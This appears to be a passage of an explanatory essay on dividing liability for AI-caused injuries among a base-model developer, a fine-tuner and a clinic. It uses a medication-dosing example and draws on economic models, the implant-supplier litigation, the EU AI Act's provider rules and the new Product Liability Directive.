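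Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for repair. An English court refused to award the mill its lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. Under that rule, a miller who wants the carrier to cover such losses has to say how much is at stake, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

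Suppose the fine-tuner's tests show that the medication tool often gets children's doses wrong. If the clinic bears the loss when the contract is silent, the fine-tuner is better off not telling the clinic. If the fine-tuner bears the loss, the fine-tuner will want a clause that excludes advice about children. The clinic learns of the weakness from that clause and can have a pharmacist check children's prescriptions.

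A penalty default makes a firm disclose a risk only if the firm has to name that specific risk to exclude liability for it. If a blanket "as is" clause were enough, the fine-tuner could escape liability without disclosing anything. Someone reading the contract must also notice the clause. Not everyone accepts that penalty defaults exist. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), the law professor Eric Posner argued that courts had other reasons for adopting the rules usually cited as examples.

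A presumption against the party that holds the logs and test results works in much the same way at trial. Suppose the patient, who has no records, would win only one such case in five, even when the developer is strictly liable for defects. The developer then expects to pay a fifth of the losses its model causes, so spending 4,000 on testing saves it only 2,000, and it does not test. If the court instead presumes a defect until the developer produces its records, her chances rise, and once they pass 40 percent, testing saves the developer more than it costs.

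The firm can avoid the presumption by disclosing its results. A firm with good results will gladly disclose them, and judges can draw their own conclusions about a firm that refuses. The EU directive's presumption about withheld evidence works this way, except that firms cannot contract out of it.

A firm can evade a rule that punishes only withheld documents by never creating any, for example by not running tests. The presumption should therefore also apply when a firm lacks records that a competent firm would have kept. On each issue, it should apply to whichever firm would hold the relevant records, since the developer has the results of its own tests but the clinic may have the only log of what the nurse typed.

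### Two models of a developer and a fine-tuner

The accident model leaves out that these firms work together to make money from a product they both improve. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models that relationship. The two firms first bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer then invests in the AI model's performance, the fine-tuner decides how much to add, and they divide what the product earns. In one illustration, the developer gets 80 percent of the revenue and raises performance to 21, and the fine-tuner raises it to 25. If the product earns 25, the developer receives 20 and the fine-tuner 5.

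The model assumes that both firms know each other's costs, that better performance brings in more revenue, and that each improvement costs more than the last. One can then solve the game backwards, starting with the fine-tuner's final decision, then the developer's investment, then the bargain. If costs rise with the square of the improvement, the developer invests δ/(2c₀) and the fine-tuner adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁), where δ is the developer's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive improvement is for the developer and the fine-tuner. Each firm's effort is proportional to its share of revenue, which creates the same problem as the equal thirds, where the firms split losses.

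Even a developer that could dictate the terms will therefore sometimes share revenue. If the fine-tuner's cost measure is half the developer's, the developer earns most by keeping two thirds of the revenue and using the other third to pay for the fine-tuner's work. Laufer and colleagues also found that, when a model has many potential fine-tuners, each will improve the model, resell it unchanged, or stay out of the market. Liability could change which of these a firm does. A fine-tuner that would have to pay for every accident faces an extra expected cost of at least 20,000 a year per clinic, and it may decide not to enter medicine. This effect of liability is an inference from Laufer and colleagues' economic model, which doesn't include accidents, safety rules or liability.

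*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to the same researchers' earlier work. The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the fine-tuner or both. The developer then chooses how much to invest in performance and safety, the fine-tuner adds to both, and the two firms share the revenue. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. The model assumes heavy penalties for breaking the rule, so a firm either complies or leaves.

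A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the fine-tuner can make the product less safe than having no rule. In the simplest version of the model, safety is the product's only attribute and revenue equals the final safety level. If the firms split revenue evenly and have the same costs, then without regulation the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the fine-tuner raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

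Now suppose the regulator requires the fine-tuner to reach 0.49, slightly less than it was already achieving. The developer then invests nothing, because it knows the fine-tuner must reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the fine-tuner's falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in the market. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49.

That drop is tiny, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to carry on as before. Laufer and colleagues proved that a harmful minimum exists however the firms split the revenue, provided each gets a share. The harmful range widens as the developer's share grows.

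The version with both performance and safety gives similar results. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with different minimums and revenue splits, and found that letting the firms bargain over the split did not prevent the problem. Safety could also fall when the regulator set minimums for both firms but put most of the burden on the fine-tuner, though it never fell when only the developer had a minimum.

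Well-chosen safety minimums for both firms can leave everyone better off. In the simple version, if the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the fine-tuner must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The firms could earn that much without a regulator, but neither can trust the other to do its part, because each pays the full cost of its own effort and receives only half of the revenue it brings in. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

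These results concern safety standards and do not carry over directly to liability, because nobody in the model is injured, sues or pays damages. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits, taxes or something else. He compares a rule for fine-tuners alone to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

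Safety can fall only if the developer was already investing in it voluntarily because buyers pay more for a safer product. In the clinic case, nobody takes precautions unless the law gives them a reason to, so making the fine-tuner liable is a partial improvement that lowers the total cost from 30,000 to 25,000. The warning matters more where developers already test their models to protect their reputation, because a developer that knows its licensees will pay for any accident might cut back on testing.

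The results also depend on how courts define the duty. A court that asks whether the fine-tuner's finished tool was safe enough applies something close to the minimum in the economic model. If the court instead asks whether each firm took its own sensible precautions, the developer cannot rely on others to make up for precautions it skipped. Competition could also change the results, since the analysis mostly considers one developer and one fine-tuner. The analysis also assumes that the fine-tuner can only add to safety, but in practice fine-tuning can damage an AI model's safeguards.

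### When lawsuits reached the suppliers of medical implants

The medical implant industry offers evidence of what happens when liability moves up a supply chain. In the 1980s, implant makers bought polymers and silicone from large chemical companies such as DuPont, which warned that the device makers were responsible for testing. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Many patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had money to pay damages. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers became wary of the whole implant business, and many withdrew.

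Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new devices using American medical device patents that firms applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to study products that were not involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices.

The fall in patenting could have had other causes, such as patients losing confidence in implants generally or implant makers fearing suits against themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same worries but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patenting fell significantly more among the American firms. Device approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration also declined.

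Galasso and Luo found no drop in the suppliers' polymer patents, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' sales, so they lost little by leaving the market, while the implant makers lost a material they needed. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), the published version, reports the same contrast.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing or making the device. Suppliers can still be liable if their material does not meet the agreed specifications. Implant patenting began a gradual recovery four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as illustrative, and because the delay was so long, something other than the Act may have caused the recovery.

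Galasso and Luo put the potential cost of the lost medical devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That estimate does not subtract the injuries that patients avoided because the devices never reached them, so it cannot show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Liability also does not always discourage innovation, because firms invent things to avoid being sued. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research, and an earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that device patenting declined in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits.

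More recent work suggests that the damage can be quite contained. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) studied lawsuits against leading device firms. The defendants introduced fewer new products, as did other firms in the same device category. But the decline did not spread to other categories, and Galasso and Luo saw no slowdown in patenting.

According to the implant study, the same thing could happen in AI, because the harms are hard to predict and many downstream firms are small enough to go bankrupt. The clinic case has both features. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and earns 60,000 a year from the fine-tuner's licence. With three clinics, its expected cost is 4,000 for tests plus 20,000 per clinic for the remaining risk, or 64,000 in total. It would have to raise its price or stop licensing for medical use, which Google's terms already exclude.

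The comparison is weakened by the fact that DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, since the problem lay in how Vitek used the material. In the clinic case, a developer that tests its base model removes a third of the risk. A shield like the 1998 Act would have done little to reduce safety in the implant business, but in the clinic case it would remove the developer's reason to run those tests, which are the cheapest precaution available.

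### Where the loss should fall

The case for making the developer liable by default rests on how cheaply it can take precautions, since its tests protect the customers of every fine-tuner at once. A large developer can also usually pay damages, and it holds the test results that the patient needs. Lior, Bessent and Trahan all lean towards such a rule.

Under the developer default, the fine-tuner has no legal reason to evaluate its own tool, which is why that default reaches only 24,000. The developer could require an evaluation in its licence, but it would have to check thousands of licensees it knows little about. Given the implant study, there is also a realistic danger that the developer will withdraw from risky fields. I expect this problem to be less severe in medicine if the developer wants that market for itself, as OpenAI apparently does.

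The closest precedent for a fine-tuner default is the 1998 Act, which left liability with the firm that designed and made the device. The fine-tuner chose the medical purpose, put its name on the tool and can negotiate with both of the other firms. With free bargaining, it would pay the developer to test. In practice, a firm with 20 staff has little bargaining power with a large developer, and under the standard terms it may have promised to cover the developer's losses. It may also be unable to pay 1,000,000, and a firm that would go bankrupt before paying in full has less reason to be careful.

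Reed and colleagues' position on duties to regulators comes closest to supporting a deployer default. The clinic is the last firm that can catch an error, and only the clinic can make sure that a nurse enters the patient's weight correctly. That is a good reason to make the clinic pay for its own mistakes, but little reason to make it pay for other firms' mistakes, because it can do little about a flaw in the model's weights. In the example, the clinic default gives the worst result, and it would improve only if the clinic's review became much cheaper or much more effective.

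Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that policymakers should ask which contributions they need from each firm, and how a rule for one firm changes what the others do, rather than search for the single best firm to hold responsible. A company that adapts a model to summarise doctors' notes can validate it in a clinic, but cannot easily find flaws inherited from the base model. This is an argument for placing duties on both firms, whatever legal form those duties take.

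In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) propose making liability the main way of regulating AI and dividing it between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. Some harm arises because the world changes and the training data goes out of date, as when a medical authority revises a recommended dose. Other harm arises because somebody manipulates the data to change what the model does. Kretschmer and colleagues argue that a firm that expects to be liable has to know what went into its system and how to retrain it.

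This is shared liability, but not joint and several liability, which helps the patient most because she does not have to work out who was at fault. The effect of joint and several liability on safety depends on how the firms then divide the damages among themselves. Equal shares can lead every firm to spend nothing on safety when the tool has a single customer. Shares based on fault come close to the negligence rule and its 19,000, but someone has to establish who was at fault, and the firms will spend money arguing about it.

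Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, believes that firms dealing with each other can best divide responsibility for foreseeable harms by contract. He is sceptical of broad tort liability, which he thinks could badly slow American software, but he does not defend the status quo, and calls fighting for it the riskiest course for the industry. In the system he sketches, AI agents would negotiate the terms for each use, so a hospital might get a less generous indemnity than a florist. AI companies that took part would receive a shield from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models.

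Ball does not intend the proposal to deal with catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, and he allows that a more familiar compromise may be wiser in the near term. One such compromise would protect companies from liability if they follow industry best practices, which is close to a negligence rule with the standard written down in advance.

Ball is betting that negotiation will become cheap. In the clinic case, if agents could strike a deal among all three firms for 1,000, the total would be 20,000 whichever firm was liable at the outset, so the choice of default would hardly matter for safety. But the agents would still need to know the risks, and a firm could hide its test results from them just as it can from human negotiators.

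The patient poses a harder problem because she has no contract with the developer. A reader who commented on Ball's essay pointed out that the main dispute is about injured people in this position. Ball's contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the patient would have no part in negotiating it, and the firms would save money by setting it low. If they agreed to pay her at most 300,000, the developer's tests would save the firms only 3,000 and the fine-tuner's evaluation another 3,000. Neither precaution would be worth its cost to them, so the patient would face the full 3 percent risk even if the firms bargained freely. A contract-first default can therefore achieve the safety that Coase's argument predicts only if the minimum terms, or a tort claim that the firms cannot waive, make them take her whole loss into account.

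## How the EU AI Act decides who is the provider after a model is modified

Firms that bargain only with each other can ignore the patient's interests, which is one reason for the law to set safety duties that no contract can remove. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the main source of such duties for AI in the EU. It places most of them on the "provider", so when one firm trains a model and another changes it, each firm's duties depend largely on which of them is the provider.

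The patient's compensation does not depend directly on who counts as the provider under the Act, because the Act creates no general right to damages. She can complain to the authority that supervises AI products in her country, which can fine the responsible firm or make it correct or withdraw the tool. To recover her 1,000,000, she has to use product liability or negligence law, where a breach of the Act's safety rules may help her prove that the tool was defective. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a firm that modifies a model may owe damages even if the Act does not treat it as a provider.

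### Who has which duties

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a user interface. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Some general-purpose models also have "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out what providers of general-purpose models must do, both with and without systemic risk.

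| Role | Main duties | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | Developer |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, and also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Developer, if its model is among the most capable |
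| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, make human oversight possible, pass a conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale | Fine-tuner |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs | Clinic |

A conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it is sold. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a system can be high-risk for two reasons. Its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws cover medical devices, and software that advises on treatment usually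 needs an independent assessment, so the clinic's tool is very likely high-risk.

The fine-tuner is the tool's provider from the start because it built the tool and sells it under its own name. The developer remains the provider of the base model. The host is a supplier to the fine-tuner, and the nurse has no separate role because she uses the tool on the clinic's behalf. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models like the developer's, while national authorities supervise medical products that contain AI, like the fine-tuner's tool. This division applies even if one company made both the model and the product.

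Under this division, the fine-tuner must meet a demanding safety standard, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model mostly has to supply documents. A developer whose model has systemic risk must also look for large-scale dangers, but these would not normally include wrong doses at one clinic. In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, a division like this can make the product less safe if the fine-tuner's standard is too low.

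### How another firm can become the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system after any of three events.

| Event | Example | Can a contract change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | The clinic puts its logo on the tool | Yes |
| A firm substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The clinic retrains the tool on its own patient records | No |
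| A firm gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose | A software company turns a general chat assistant into a dosing tool | No |

A contract can override only the rebranding clause. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the current text, this clause applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so it is a default rule in the strict sense. If the clinic puts its logo on the tool and the sales contract doesn't allocate the provider's duties, the clinic takes on all of them, but if the contract leaves them with the fine-tuner, they appear to stay there.

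The clauses on modification and change of purpose do not let the parties reallocate the obligations by contract, so the authority will hold the firm that made the change responsible regardless of the contract.

Hacker and Holweg defend the rebranding rule, arguing that a firm that lends its reputation to a system should answer for it. They would extend the rule to general-purpose models by analogy. If a business called Prompt Company offered its staff a version of GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT", it would become the model's provider, but not if it chose an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The rule is therefore easy to follow, but a firm can avoid it just by choosing a different name, which makes no one safer.

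A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer later also uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to be substantial. He finds the case harder to judge if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, or moves the shortlist cut-off in a settings screen that the vendor supplied.

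The clinic would probably be making a substantial modification if it used the tool on children when the provider had assessed it only for adults, but it might not be if it changed how readily the tool issues warnings.

The fine-tuner can influence when its customers become providers in its place, because the definition depends on what the provider foresaw. If the fine-tuner's assessment already covers regular retraining and a range of warning settings, a clinic that stays within that range does not become the provider. A narrower assessment is cheaper for the fine-tuner but makes the clinic more likely to become the provider. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice, which divides the burden of reassessment in advance of any modification.

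An update by the developer is harder to classify. Suppose a new version of the base model makes the tool worse at spotting drug interactions. Read literally, Article 25 could make the developer the tool's provider, as the third party that modified a high-risk system. Schnurr treats the effect of a model update on systems built on that model as an open question.

Risk can also change without any substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, to warn staff when a patient deteriorates on the ward. The warning system sets its alarm threshold based on the first system's score. A planned update makes that score more accurate for elderly patients, but the warning system may perform worse because it now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on. The update is probably not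 a substantial modification, and nobody has modified the warning system, so Article 25 makes no new firm responsible.

The change-of-purpose rule covers general-purpose systems such as chat assistants, but its reach is disputed. Hacker and Holweg argue that an employer whose personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the result by hand. Schnurr is less certain about employees who use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and he warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

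The strict reading is hard to apply, since an employer that used ChatGPT for one afternoon could hardly carry out a conformity assessment of it. If doctors ask a general chatbot about doses, it is even less clear whether their clinic becomes the provider, because EU medical device law relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose.

The rule fits AI agents badly on either reading. Article 25 assumes that someone changed the system's purpose, but an agent may enter a high-risk field during a larger task without anyone deciding to use it there.

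### What the original provider and suppliers still owe

After a takeover, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. The 2024 text required it to supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access but didn't explain what these included. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, amends that text. Where relevant, the original provider must now hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

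The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on clinical use would probably be clear enough. The rule works like a mild penalty default, but providers can opt out with a standard sentence, so buyers learn nothing about particular flaws. Schnurr notes that it is still unclear what form such a restriction must take, or whether the provider must also enforce it with technical safeguards.

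This exception is awkwardly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's status. Under a literal reading, a provider that prohibited high-risk use would remain the provider of the system it had tried to prevent, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

In the clinic case, the developer supplied only a model, not a complete system, so its duties come from a different paragraph. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

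The 2026 amendment added the express mention of an "AI model" to this paragraph. In April 2026, a press report said that the amendment would extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The text in the Official Journal does so only in the rule on written agreements, which now names models. The duty to cooperate after a takeover still applies only to the firm that first supplied a system.

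Even this addition may have changed little. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), which appeared before the amendment became law, already counted models among the "components" that the old wording covered. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide that lists eleven changes to the Act, leaves out the changes to Article 25.

The rule on written agreements has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. A developer that licenses only the model therefore can't opt out by prohibiting such use, although a developer that offers a chat system can opt out of cooperating once another company takes over as provider. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their conduct, such as advertising the model to hospitals, shows that they had accepted it. He would also apply the rule only to suppliers that have a direct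 contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

Both proposals would reduce the burden on large technology suppliers. Schnurr wrote the two reports for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He takes sole responsibility for the content. His main argument, which does not depend on who benefits, is that suppliers may refuse to supply the medical sector at all if the duties are too uncertain, just as the chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers.

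### When the written agreement is missing or silent

According to Schnurr, the firms cannot waive their responsibilities under the written-agreement rule, but they may decide how to cooperate as long as the provider can comply with the Act. If they make no agreement, the Act has no standard terms that apply instead. The AI Office may publish model terms, but these would be voluntary.

If the developer's licence does not cover information sharing or injury claims, the fine-tuner still has all its duties as provider. If it cannot complete its risk assessment without the developer's test results, it must get the evidence another way or keep the tool off the market. The developer has less to lose, because the Act's main list of finable breaches, as adopted in 2024, includes the duties of providers and deployers but omits Article 25. The penalty for a missing agreement therefore depends largely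 on national law.

Regardless of the licence terms, the developer, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must document the model's capabilities, limitations and training data for firms that build on it, including the fine-tuner. Schnurr regards this documentation as a natural starting point but expects high-risk uses to require more. For example, a fine-tuner assessing a medication tool might need the base model's error rates on questions about drugs, which a general description could leave out.

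The problem is harder if the fine-tuner obtained the model through a cloud host and has no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends that requests follow the existing contracts, with the fine-tuner asking the host and the host asking the developer. He acknowledges that Article 25 mostly does not address requests between suppliers. A written agreement may be impossible with a website that the tool retrieves information from while answering a question, because the site's operator may not know that a medical tool is using it.

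The parties could have a complete agreement under Article 25 without settling who pays the 1,000,000, because the required terms concern information and assistance. But not having an agreement might count against the fine-tuner in court, since a judge could well find it careless to sell a medical tool without first asking the developer about known failures.

### The one-third compute test

The fine-tuner changed the model as well as building a system around it, so it might also be the provider of a new general-purpose model. Article 25 does not settle this because it covers only systems. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a firm that modifies a model has duties only for the modification, but it does not specify which modifications trigger those duties.

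The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

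If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, it applies a fallback threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) allows estimates of training compute based on either the hardware used or the model's architecture. A common architecture-based formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. Suppose the developer's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The fine-tuner then trains all the parameters on 100 million tokens of medical text, going through it three times.

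| | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Medical fine-tuning | 300 million | 1.26 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuner used one fifty-thousandth of the computing used to train the original model. To cross the threshold, it would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, far more than a firm with 20 staff is likely to collect or pay to process.

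The fallback threshold for this model is 3.3 × 10²² operations, about 63 times lower than the true threshold. A much larger firm that trained the model on 100 billion tokens would therefore become a provider only if it could not estimate the computing used to train the original model. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask developers for that figure, though developers have no particular reason to supply it.

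A firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may also have duties. According to Orrick, if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the additional safety duties. The guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications count together, so Orrick advises firms to keep a running total.

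A licence can also change who counts as the model's provider, regardless of how much computing the modification used. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a firm that builds a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider if the original developer is outside the EU and has expressly excluded use there. A small fine-tuner that overlooked such a clause could become responsible for documenting a base model it did not train.

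The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### What the compute test misses

Hacker and Holweg's main objection to the compute test is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Fine-tuning on little data sometimes changes a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and a few malicious examples can do serious damage. The test also misses changes that involve no training, such as giving the model new standing instructions or connecting it to a database of documents.

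One option is to treat all fine-tuning as a substantial modification unless tests show that the risks are unchanged. This would match the Act's focus on risk, but many small firms could not do the testing. A compute threshold on its own is much simpler but misses some of the most harmful changes.

Hacker and Holweg therefore propose keeping the threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. It draws on failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. They discuss an earlier consultation draft of the guidelines, but the final version kept the draft's one-third test.

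A scan of the clinic's tool would quickly reveal the danger of wrong doses, so the fine-tuner would probably become a model provider under this proposal. That would add little because the fine-tuner already has the stricter duties of a high-risk system provider. Hacker and Holweg conclude that liability law and the high-risk rules are enough to deal with a similar example, in which a maintenance tool endangers workers because it uses outdated manuals.

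Their proposal matters more for products outside the high-risk categories. Someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and release it as a chatbot. If the modifier were not a provider, nobody would have to assess the new dangers, since the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. One weakness is that firms may disagree about what counts as a major risk, whereas they can calculate in advance whether a modification will reach a third of the original computing. The proposal's legal basis is also uncertain because it depends on applying Article 25 to models by analogy.

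Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update a model's documentation after a modification that stays below the threshold. The guidelines seem to imply that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed.

The gap exists only when a different firm does the fine-tuning. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's life cycle. If the developer had trained its own model on the medical text, it would have had to update its documentation. When the fine-tuner does the same training, the developer may still be responsible for the documentation but has no right under the Act to the information it needs.

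Orrick recommends that developers close the gap by contract. A licence could require fine-tuners to report modifications, allow audits, pay for updated disclosures and cover any regulatory fines their breaches cause. The developer in the clinic case has none of these rights if its licence is silent. As the provider of a high-risk tool, the fine-tuner must document its training data, but the Act does not require it to send those records to the developer.

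Hacker and Holweg also recommend that the developer test the base model in general conditions, that the modifier test the adapted model in its intended setting, and that someone keep a copy of the original. After the patient's injury, an expert could ask both versions the nurse's question. If only the fine-tuned model recommended the wrong dose, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If both did, the flaw was probably already in the base model, though the fine-tuner might still be at fault for missing it.

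### When the rules begin to apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, such as medical devices. Until then, the fine-tuner has to comply with medical device law but not with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

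The Act may also treat medical tools differently by 2028. The amendment allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including those in Article 25, for products covered by safety laws that provide at least equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It also promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain, but Schnurr described them in June 2026 as still forthcoming.

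If the fine-tuner lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before 2 August 2028, a further exemption lets it keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new high-risk requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. The fine-tuner therefore has a reason to release the tool early and avoid significant changes, even if retraining would make its medication advice safer.

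## How the EU Product Liability Directive names the liable party and presumes a defect

Because the AI Act gives the patient no damages, her best claim in the EU for the 1,000,000 is usually product liability, which does not require proof that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on such claims. It determines which firms must pay for a defective product and when a court must presume that it was defective.

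### Which countries have adopted the rules

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. The new rules cover products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

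By the count in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only three of the 27 countries had finished in August.

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
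| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament also adopted its act in October, and that the act applies from 9 December. At least four countries have therefore adopted the new rules, and Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to doing so in August. Some of the others will probably be late.

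If a country misses the deadline, the patient normally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may have a claim against the state for its delay. Otherwise she has to rely on the country's old product liability law, even if the clinic bought its tool in 2027. The old rules also still govern products sold before 9 December 2026, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

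### What the patient can claim for

The new directive settles that disagreement by including software in its definition of a product. Nicolas notes that the delivery method makes no difference, so a clinic is using a product whether it downloads a tool or logs in to a hosted one. The only software the directive excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

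The fine-tuner might still argue that bad advice is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. It ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper whose health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. The fine-tuner's argument is weaker for a medication tool. A newspaper only prints its columnist's advice, but the tool itself produces the recommended dose, so a wrong dose is a failure of the software.

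Only a natural person, not a company, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that is not used professionally. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for work.

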